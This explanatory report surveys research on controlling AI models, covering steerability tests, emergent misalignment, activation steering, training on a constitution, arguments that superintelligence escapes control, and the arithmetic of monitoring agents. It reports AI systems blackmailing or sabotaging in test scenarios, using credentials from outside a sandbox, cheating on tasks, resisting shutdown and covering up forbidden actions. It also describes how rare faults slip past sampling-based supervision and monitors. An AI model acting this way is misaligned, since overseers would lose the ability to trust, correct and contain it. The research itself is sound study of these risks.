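| An even number or an odd one | not all | all | not all |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
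| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Qwen3-4B scored perfectly on formality and on even and odd numbers. It did worst on word length, where it often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still failed the test for full control. The strict fourth step may explain this, because a single bad opening removes a value.

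Image generators had trouble with simple requests about the number and position of objects. In the counting test, the requests were for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, drew more objects when more were requested, with a correlation above 0.9, but its count was typically off by about 3.5. Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of object. When asked to place an object in a corner or the centre of the picture, the models tended to put it in the centre regardless. FLUX-s could place objects in all five positions, though often not in the one requested.

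### A reachable value may not be available on request

The gap between reaching a value and controlling it was clearest in requests for images with a specific colour saturation, from 0% to 100%. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range, so they were fully controllable by the formal definition. But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for 80% was hardly more likely to produce a vivid picture than asking for 20%.

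The definition allows this because it requires only that some input lead to each value. A model whose outputs fell equally often into each of ten bins, whatever the request, would meet the definition, but a user who wanted one particular bin would get it only 10% of the time. To get a value reliably, a user has to know a request that produces it nearly every time.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested whether people can find a prompt that produces the image they want. They showed 277 people images from ten image generators and asked them to reproduce each image in five attempts, using the model that had made it. The model could certainly produce something like the target, so any failure was a failure to steer it. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the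 time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Even that improvement may have little to do with users' skill. A program that rewrote a person's first prompt without any information about the target achieved more than half of the same gain, because it produced more images to choose from. Vafa and colleagues then let users pick from suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting their prompts. This improved results more than twice as much as rewriting prompts did, so part of the problem is that words are a poor way to specify pictures.

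More careful wording may not give users much more control over text. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), which covers requests to change features such as formality and reading difficulty, detailed instructions and numerical scales brought only minor improvements. *GenCtrl*, however, found large gains from examples.

A model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable. Vafa and colleagues note that it would be useless to anyone who wanted a different output.

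### When the guarantee ends

The sampling formula is unusually general because it assumes nothing about how the model works. It can be used with any distribution of prompts, but each result describes only the distribution that the researchers sampled. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that a certificate of this kind holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution", but *GenCtrl*, which Amo Alonso also worked on, states in its section on limitations that the guarantee does not transfer to new inputs, new openings or a new readout.

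In the formality experiment, adding five examples to the request made two models fully controllable without changing the models themselves. The researchers had also checked by hand that some prompt could produce each formality value they requested. A value the method labels unreachable is therefore one that came up too rarely in the sampled conversations, and some prompt may still produce it. The label helps describe what ordinary users can control, but it is little guide to what a determined user could do with prompts outside the sample.

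The guarantee also may not hold under a new measure, because the same replies may fall into different bins. For example, if the formality scorer is very sensitive to capital letters, a model could hit every target by adding or removing capitals, while a scorer based on vocabulary would show almost no control. The developer can also invalidate the guarantee by updating the model. A hospital that wanted a lasting guarantee would have to test the model on a sample of its own patients' opening messages and repeat the test after every update.

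### Several aspects at once

People usually care about more than one aspect of a reply. If formality, length and reading difficulty each have ten bins, there are 1,000 combinations. No more than 1,000 combinations can each have a share of at least 1/1,000, so a test that hopes to find them all cannot set p any higher than 1/N. With p = 1/N and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Aspects with ten bins each | Combinations (N) | Conversations per opening |
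|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 51 |
| 2 | 100 | 757 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9,899 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 16.8 million |

With 60 openings, six aspects would take about a billion conversations. Twenty yes-or-no aspects, a short list for judging medical advice, make about as many combinations as six aspects with ten bins each.

These figures measure the work needed to map everything users can reach. Reaching one chosen combination may take much less work, so the table does not prove that controlling six aspects is impossible.

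The Apple researchers add that correlated aspects reduce N. If formal text always had long words, most combinations of formality and word length would never occur, and the test could ignore them. If three aspects always varied together, there would be only 10 combinations to find instead of 1,000. But users could not get the missing combinations either. Someone who wanted formal text in short words would be unable to get it, just as the doctor could not hold a drug and its by-product at separate levels. Amo Alonso and Pavone say the next step for this research is to test correlated features jointly.

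When there are too many combinations, *GenCtrl* recommends a coarser split, such as safe and unsafe, which reduces N to 2. With p = 0.05, each opening then needs 72 conversations. This is practical, but it can miss anything unsafe that happens in fewer than one conversation in twenty. Catching behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would take about 3.7 million per opening by the same formula. Someone also has to supply a readout that can tell safe replies from unsafe ones, the judge that Melo and colleagues found hard to write.

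### Earlier theories of prompting

Control theorists had begun to study prompts a few years earlier. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user could steer a chatbot into any "state of mind". They defined a meaning as a set of sentences treated as equivalent. A language model could in principle express any meaning by chance, though usually with a tiny probability, so they proposed a stronger standard. Under this standard, a model is controllable if some prompt makes it almost certain to express the chosen meaning.

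Soatto and colleagues argued that well-trained chatbots meet this standard, but their argument needs strong assumptions. One of their theorems requires that, with the rest of the text fixed, each possible next token results from exactly one choice of a single earlier token. In real models, different choices can lead to the same next token, as when "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France was" both lead to "Paris". The researchers assumed, but did not show, that a similar condition holds for meanings. In practical terms, they concluded that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot anywhere, and that its designers could add safeguards that keep it away from bad states, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

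In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) objected that an earlier analysis covered only sentences a person might plausibly write, leaving out strange inputs, which may be the most powerful. Using three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they took passages from Wikipedia and searched by computer for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The search succeeded in at least 97% of cases when the target was the token that actually came next, and in at least 85% when it was one of the model's own 75 most likely tokens. When the targets were spread evenly from the most likely token in the vocabulary to the least likely, it succeeded in 46% of cases with Falcon-7b.

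These are minimum figures, because a search can fail even when a working prompt exists. The task was very different from the one in the later formality experiments, whose results look far worse. Here, a search program had to find a string that changed one token, whereas the later experiments tested whether ordinary requests could control a whole reply.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that prompts of a given length cannot produce some outputs from a single attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between words. The layer's output mixes contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. If the fixed text pushes the output a distance d from the target, and each prompt token can cancel at most a distance c, then no prompt of k tokens can reach the target when d > kc. With d = 3 and c = 0.5, for example, prompts of up to five tokens must fail, while longer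 ones may or may not work. The theorem covers only one of a language model's dozens of layers.

Researchers have since extended control theory beyond prompts to editing a model's parameters, adjusting its activations and connecting its internal state to an outside controller, as surveyed in *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026).

### Behaviours that training makes rare

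Surprisingly, the prompt search could sometimes make one of the model's least likely tokens its most likely one using four tokens or fewer, so a token's low probability was weak protection against users eliciting it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a related theorem about whole behaviours. Under certain assumptions, if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare but does not remove it, some prompt will bring it back.

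They treat the model's probabilities P as a mixture of two parts,

P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and w is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. A prompt changes the weights, because it is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Let β be the least evidence, on average, that one more sentence written by the bad part gives for telling the two apart. The theorem says that there is a prompt of about

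(1/β)(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model behaves as badly as the bad part, to within a margin ε.

The length depends on the logarithm of w, so making a behaviour much rarer adds little to the length. Suppose β is 5 and ε is 0.01. If w is one in a million, the formula gives a length of four sentences. If further training makes the bad part a million times rarer, the formula gives seven.

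The theorem applies only when w is greater than zero, so it does not cover a behaviour that training has removed completely. It also assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. These assumptions are hard to check because nobody has a natural way to split a real model into two such parts. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a patient asking an ordinary question is likely to type it.

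*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit on how much any training method can achieve, given a fixed reward and a fixed starting model. The limit assumes an ideal reward, but developers have to work with imperfect ones.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies only to the model. A hospital that trained its chatbot to avoid stating doses could not assume that it would never state one, even if testers had seen no failures. The filter that deletes digits does not have this weakness.

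## Whether changing one behaviour leaves the others alone

If a hospital trains its chatbot not to state doses, the training changes parameters that also produce the chatbot's seizure warnings and small talk, so those replies may change too, for better or worse. A filter that deletes digits from the chatbot's replies would leave the model itself unchanged.

### Shared parameters and overlapping directions

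Each step of gradient descent adjusts all the parameters. Replies to questions outside the current batch depend on the same parameters, and nothing in the procedure keeps those replies from changing.

Behaviours are also linked through the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Many features of text, such as formality or refusal, roughly correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Suppose formality has the direction a = (1, 0) and refusal has the direction b = (0.3, 0.954). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Adding 2a to the activations raises the reading for formality by 2 and the reading for refusal by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A developer who wanted only more formal replies would also push the model towards refusing.

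With two features, the developer can avoid this by pushing along a − 0.3b, which is at right angles to b. The push has to be about 5% longer to have the same effect on formality. Protecting more features is harder. In a plane, no direction is at right angles to both b and a third feature, unless those two lie on the same line. In general, protecting n independent features in n dimensions leaves no direction to push in.

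Language models seem to have far more features than dimensions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. A layer typically has only thousands of dimensions. So many directions can fit because nearly all of them are almost at right angles to each other. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. Pushing along one direction has a tiny effect on each of the others, but there are millions of others, and related features overlap more than random ones. Researchers have studied this arrangement, called *superposition*, mostly in very small networks, so how much it explains about large ones is uncertain.

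### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 examples. Each paired a request for Python code with a reply whose code had a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the share of misaligned answers at 20%, or 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

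The original experiment had two control models. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more informative because the code was identical, so the broad change must have come from writing insecure code for people who had not asked for it.

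Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the ordinary version, so the effect was not simply a loss of safety training.

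The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy. However, models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned on the main test, although they deceived people more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

The size of the effect varies with the model and the data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

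### Why the change spreads

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one to the original model's activations. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models largely restored their alignment.

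They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Strengthening a villainous or sarcastic character is one way to make bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens that character's other habits. This would also explain the second control, since a helpful teacher might well write insecure code for a class. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to the features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

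A very small model shows why training might produce a broad change before a narrow one. Suppose two numbers represent each request. The first is 1 for every request, and the second is 1 for coding requests and 0 for ordinary ones. The harmfulness of the reply is w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second. Both weights start at 0, and the training examples are coding requests with a harmfulness of 1. Both numbers are 1 in every example, so gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops when each is 0.5. Ordinary requests now get a harmfulness of 0.5, although none appeared in training.

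The weights (0, 1) would fit the examples equally well without affecting ordinary requests, but training reaches them only if the examples include harmless replies to ordinary requests:

| Training examples | Final weights | Coding request | Half-coding request | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding replies | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Harmful coding replies, harmless ordinary ones | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
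| Harmful replies to both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real networks, which are nonlinear, also seem to favour the broad solution. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which training produced broad misalignment by default, with a different internal representation from narrow misalignment. Changing the learning schedule does not seem to help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

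In the small model, the harm spreads to other requests in proportion to how much they share with the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on real networks in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 questions people had asked chatbots and measured, before any harmful training, how far the model's activations for each question were from the average for the training examples. After training, the more distant questions generally got less harmful answers. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and data was −0.73, where −1 would mean distance predicted the order perfectly. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. Still, the result suggests that developers could predict roughly where a change will spread before they make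 it.

Misalignment depended on the format of the examples as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. Format also affected the internal direction associated with misalignment. In one model, Olmo, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with about zero for bad medical advice and insecure code.

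A fix for the effects of one kind of harmful training can worsen the effects of another. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction that the researchers had found in that model cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil persona. *Persona Features* suggests that it is, as does *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, which found that different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar directions. The findings are compatible if training strengthens a persona that appears more readily in some contexts than in others.

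### Attempts to keep the change narrow

The second row of the small model suggests mixing in good examples as a remedy. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by combining insecure code with harmless chat in various proportions. They then asked the standard test questions both normally and with an instruction to answer inside a piece of Python code.

| Share of misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
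|---|---|---|
| Normal questions, up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested the model with only normal questions would have thought the problem was solved. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the normal questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

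Good examples can also be added after the harmful training. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to restore a model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, and even then the Python format brought back misaligned answers 0.41% of the time.

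A third method, *inoculation prompting*, adds a line explaining the bad behaviour to the training examples. Developers leave the line out when they deploy the model, hoping the behaviour will disappear too. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on examples that led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts with a certain format. They added the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never used the name without a system prompt, but used it nearly every time with that line as the system prompt. Some also used it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because that instruction shared enough words with the original to set off the behaviour.

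Inoculation has worked better in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when the model was tested without the added line. They think it helped that the model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning. In their own tests, both conditions reduced the hidden misalignment but did not remove it.

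All three methods limit when a model misbehaves more than they limit what it does wrong. Once the right cue appears, the model can again misbehave on many subjects. Testers who don't know the training data may never try that cue. They might still detect the problem from internal readings, since Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise when only 5% of the examples were bad, well below the share at which their test questions showed any misalignment.

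### Steering one behaviour and measuring the rest

Developers can also steer a model by adjusting its activations while it runs, without retraining it. To find a direction for refusal, for example, they average the activations for questions the model refuses and subtract the average for questions it answers. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are found in a similar way, by comparing activations under instructions to be evil and to be kind. Much of the research on steering measures only whether the targeted behaviour changes.

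Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, also measured how steering one behaviour changed others. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 18 sets of test questions. The methods aimed to remove refusals, reduce two kinds of false statement, or reduce two kinds of bias. The researchers measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed, so raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. They measured side effects as the root mean square of the changes in the other scores, so changes of 3, −4 and 0 points would give √(25/3), or about 2.9 points.

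Removing refusals was easiest, and the best methods for it closed more than half the gap in two of the three models. Steering against bias closed less than a fifth of the gap, and results for false statements depended heavily on the model and method.

Side effects were uneven. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points on average. Scores for social behaviour, such as agreeing uncritically with the user, and for moral and political judgements moved by about 5 points in two models and more than 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the worst case, a measure of social behaviour fell by 76%. Steering against false statements moved one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left, so a developer could not have predicted the side effect from experience with a different model.

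Removing refusals makes a model less safe, so these results do not show what happens when developers steer towards safety. The obvious way to do that is to add the refusal direction, but this also makes models refuse harmless requests.

The side effects depended on the method. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods reduced false statements about facts outside the prompt, but one also reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt, while the other increased them. So linked behaviours do not always have to change in the same direction, and a developer can look for a steering direction with fewer side effects.

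Steering only when the prompt resembles the target also helped. For refusals, it matched the strongest unrestricted steering with much smaller side effects. It worked less well for bias, because the prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that they triggered the steering too often. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain the side effects, but their experiments did not test this.

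### Changes that ought to spread

Some changes to a model are useful only if related behaviours change too. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered weights in a single layer of a language model so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. If the model had really learned this, its answers about the tower's country and nearby sights would also have to change. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edits to models often failed to produce such related changes.

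Developers can instead teach a model a new subject by training it on many documents that discuss the subject from different angles. Anthropic uses this method with its constitution, a long statement of how its Claude models should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same content rewritten as chats. Models that remembered more of it also tended to behave better in a test where they had a chance to blackmail someone, though the documents were not about blackmail.

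That test was one of three in which Claude, acting as an agent in a fictional company, could reach its goal by doing something wrong. In the others it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the average rate of misbehaviour:

| Training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
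| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the person faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it, so they were much less like the test. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit, while training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on audits it had not targeted. Direct training can therefore make matters worse for testers, because it removes the symptom they know how to look for and may leave the underlying problem in place.

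The examples worked in either format when they gave good reasons, so the quality of the answers seems to have mattered more than the kind of conversation. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, no better than after training on simple refusals.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, and adding varied tools and instructions to the practice tasks helped a little more. This resembles the third row of the small model, where training on more than one kind of request produces behaviour that does not depend on the kind.

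These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to control a model's behaviour through its goals or character alone. But Kutasov and colleagues tested only mid-sized and smaller Claude models, and they do not think the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The models also had not fully absorbed the constitution, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

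### How far good training spreads

OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies used different documents, models and later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning concentrated on avoiding harm, which may have reinforced what the documents taught.

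Narrower repairs can sometimes work beyond the conditions they were developed in. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that AI agents designed to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they largely preserved general ability. Anthropic notes that the study did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

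In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the head of another research effort at Anthropic was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

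The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effects of the obvious kind of training spread poorly, and that they had to improve the quality and variety of the examples to do better. Harmful changes seem to spread with less careful training, since training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad code was enough to make it praise Nazis. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers call harm broad if it appears in a fifth of answers, while they expect good behaviour to hold nearly everywhere.

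Because behaviours are linked, changing one can unintentionally change others, but the links also make it possible to change many at once. A hospital training its chatbot to stop stating doses could include questions that still require a frank warning, so that the model does not learn to be evasive about medicine in general. A developer who wants a model to be honest everywhere would instead train honesty in as many different settings as possible. The developer's plan is harder to check, because a change in a model's character may affect every behaviour, including some that nobody measures, while the hospital at least knows to test first whether the chatbot still states doses.

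## Whether greater capability makes a system harder to control

Among the small Qwen models tested with *GenCtrl*, the larger ones were easier to steer. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, thinks this trend must reverse at some level of capability. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly take power from its owners instead of giving them more. The race to superintelligence would then determine only which company released a system that nobody could control.

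### Control Inversion

Aguirre says people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A hospital's ordinary booking program meets all five requirements. The programmers can read its code, rewrite it and prevent it from double-booking a surgeon, and the staff can move an appointment by hand or turn off the server.

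Now suppose the hospital puts an AI far more capable than its staff in charge of all its operations. A manager may still have the authority to cancel any decision, but would have to understand thousands of them to know which one to cancel. The off switch may still work, but if the wards depend on the AI for drugs and staffing, switching it off could kill patients. Once people no longer understand the system, the other four powers are much less useful, even if people still formally have them.

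Aguirre gives three reasons why people would not have this kind of control over a superintelligence. One is conflict, because an AI that pursues a goal may have reason to resist being changed or stopped, as the work on off switches found. People would then face a faster opponent that was better at strategy, and Aguirre expects that any restrictions they had imposed at the start would not last. He cites signs of such behaviour in existing models, including deception and resistance to shutdown.

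Speed can also make a more capable AI harder to control, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. Aguirre compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences only one hour for every 50 hours that her fast-growing company works. Her employees may be entirely loyal, but they can't wait for her answers, so they run the company without her. Aguirre concludes that control across such a gap would be impossible or meaningless.

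The last reason is that even if someone found a method of control, competition and the savings from delegating work to AI would push companies to skip it. Aguirre also expects AI to move quickly from roughly human level to superintelligence, because a system only slightly better than people could improve itself in several ways. That would leave little time to develop a method.

The argument is hard to answer because answering one part leaves others unanswered. Someone who thinks the AI will be friendly still has to deal with the slow chief executive, and someone with a technical solution still has to get every competitor to use it. Aguirre does not claim that control is logically impossible, since he allows that people might keep it by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding their abilities gradually. But he thinks this would require an almost complete reversal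 of current practice. *Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but months earlier, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) had urged people to "close the gates" to superintelligence and build other things instead.

Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. The word "permanently" makes this almost impossible to test, since anyone can describe a case of successful control as temporary. The claim also doesn't follow from the theorems of Turing and Rice, which are not about relative intelligence, or from the law of requisite variety, under which a controller who cares about only one aspect of a system may need very few responses.

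### A supervisor who reads 250 words a minute

The gap in speed is the easiest part of Aguirre's argument to put into numbers. If one person supervises 100 agents that work day and night, each writing 2,500 words a minute of reasoning, messages and code, the agents produce 360 million words a day. A supervisor who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or one in every 3,000. Reading everything would take 3,000 supervisors and leave them no time in their working day to think about what they read.

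A second program could summarise each day's work in 120,000 words. That would allow 1,200 words, about five minutes of reading, for the 3.6 million words each agent had written. Such a summary can report totals and trends well, such as which jobs the agents finished and what they cost, but it must omit almost every individual event. If an agent deleted one backup, the supervisor would learn of it only if the summarising program had flagged it as important.

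The supervisor could instead read random passages of the original text. A day's work contains 360,000 passages of 1,000 words each, and the supervisor can read 120 of them.

| Passages that contain a fault | Chance of seeing at least one in a day |
|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 11% |
| One passage a day | 0.03% |

Reading at random works well for finding habits but very badly for rare events. A supervisor looking for something that happens once a day would take about eight years, on average, to find it.

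An automatic monitor that checks every passage would greatly reduce the number of supervisors needed. Suppose it flags 99% of faulty passages and wrongly flags one harmless passage in 1,000. It would raise about 360 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. Three supervisors could read them all and would find the one daily fault on 99% of days, which is almost as good as 3,000 supervisors without a monitor. If the monitor detected only half of the faults, adding supervisors would not help, because they would never see the other half.

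Reading an alarm also doesn't undo an action the agent has already taken. The hospital could make agents wait for approval whenever the monitor raised an alarm, but an agent that triggered one in the evening might wait until morning. The gap in speed then becomes a commercial problem of the kind Aguirre describes, because a company whose competitors don't wait will be tempted to stop waiting too.

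### Weaker parties in charge

Supervisors may not need to follow a system's work if they can check the result. For example, if each of 200 nurses has one of three shifts or the day off on each of 28 days, there are more than 10³³⁷¹ possible rotas, and finding one that suits everybody can be very hard. But a simple program can check the 5,600 entries in a finished rota in a fraction of a second, to confirm that every ward has enough staff and nobody works two shifts in a row. A manager can therefore safely use a rota from a system that is much better at making them than the manager is.

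As with formal verification, the check covers only the rules somebody has written down. A rota could satisfy all of them and still give the worst shifts to the nurses who had complained about the system. Checking medical advice may be nearly as hard as producing it, because a doctor has to look for what the advice leaves out.

People also direct agents who know far more than they do. Patients decide whether surgeons may operate, and shareholders dismiss executives whose work they could not do. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a kind of corrigibility under which an agent shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. This description does not require the people to be smarter than the agent.

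But a patient, though weaker than the surgeon, has the support of courts and a profession that are not. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can ask another of similar skill, and can sue afterwards. People supervising a superintelligence would have no equally able humans to consult, and other AI systems might share its flaws. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, concludes that the stronger party has often dictated the future, and that a much smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself. History has no example of a gap as large as the one Aguirre describes, so neither set of cases is strong evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

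Critics of the conflict argument say it assumes opposition that may never arise. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI that tries to take over must choose its plan partly because the plan leads to takeover, and must see a realistic chance of success. Great ability provides the chance of success but not the reason for choosing the plan. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents can settle into arrangements other than conquest. But in those arrangements, each agent has some power over the others, and Aguirre claims that people would not keep theirs. Doubts about opposition also don't apply to the example of the slow chief executive, because her employees are loyal.

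Better models have so far tended to do what people ask more accurately, and their safeguards have improved. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. The improvement probably owes more to developers' work on safeguards than to the models' greater ability, but it shows that control can improve while capability grows.

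### Test results from late 2026

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 seem to count against Aguirre. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, did so in 3.3%. If every gain in ability made a model harder to control, Mythos 5.2 should have done worse than Mythos 5.

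In December the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of several developers' models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). It measures how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

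The leading models from three developers cheated least, and Google's two entries in the table are almost 55 points apart, so control does not consistently decline as capability increases. The table can't show that greater capability improves control either, because developers also train their models differently, and those with the best models may work hardest to prevent cheating.

Low rates of cheating also depend on how much of it is detected, so a falling rate could mean less cheating or less detection. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in 2026 on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat. On one task, which was impossible because of a setup mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which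 set off a security alert. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating. The American standards agency NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also become better at finding new ways to cheat.

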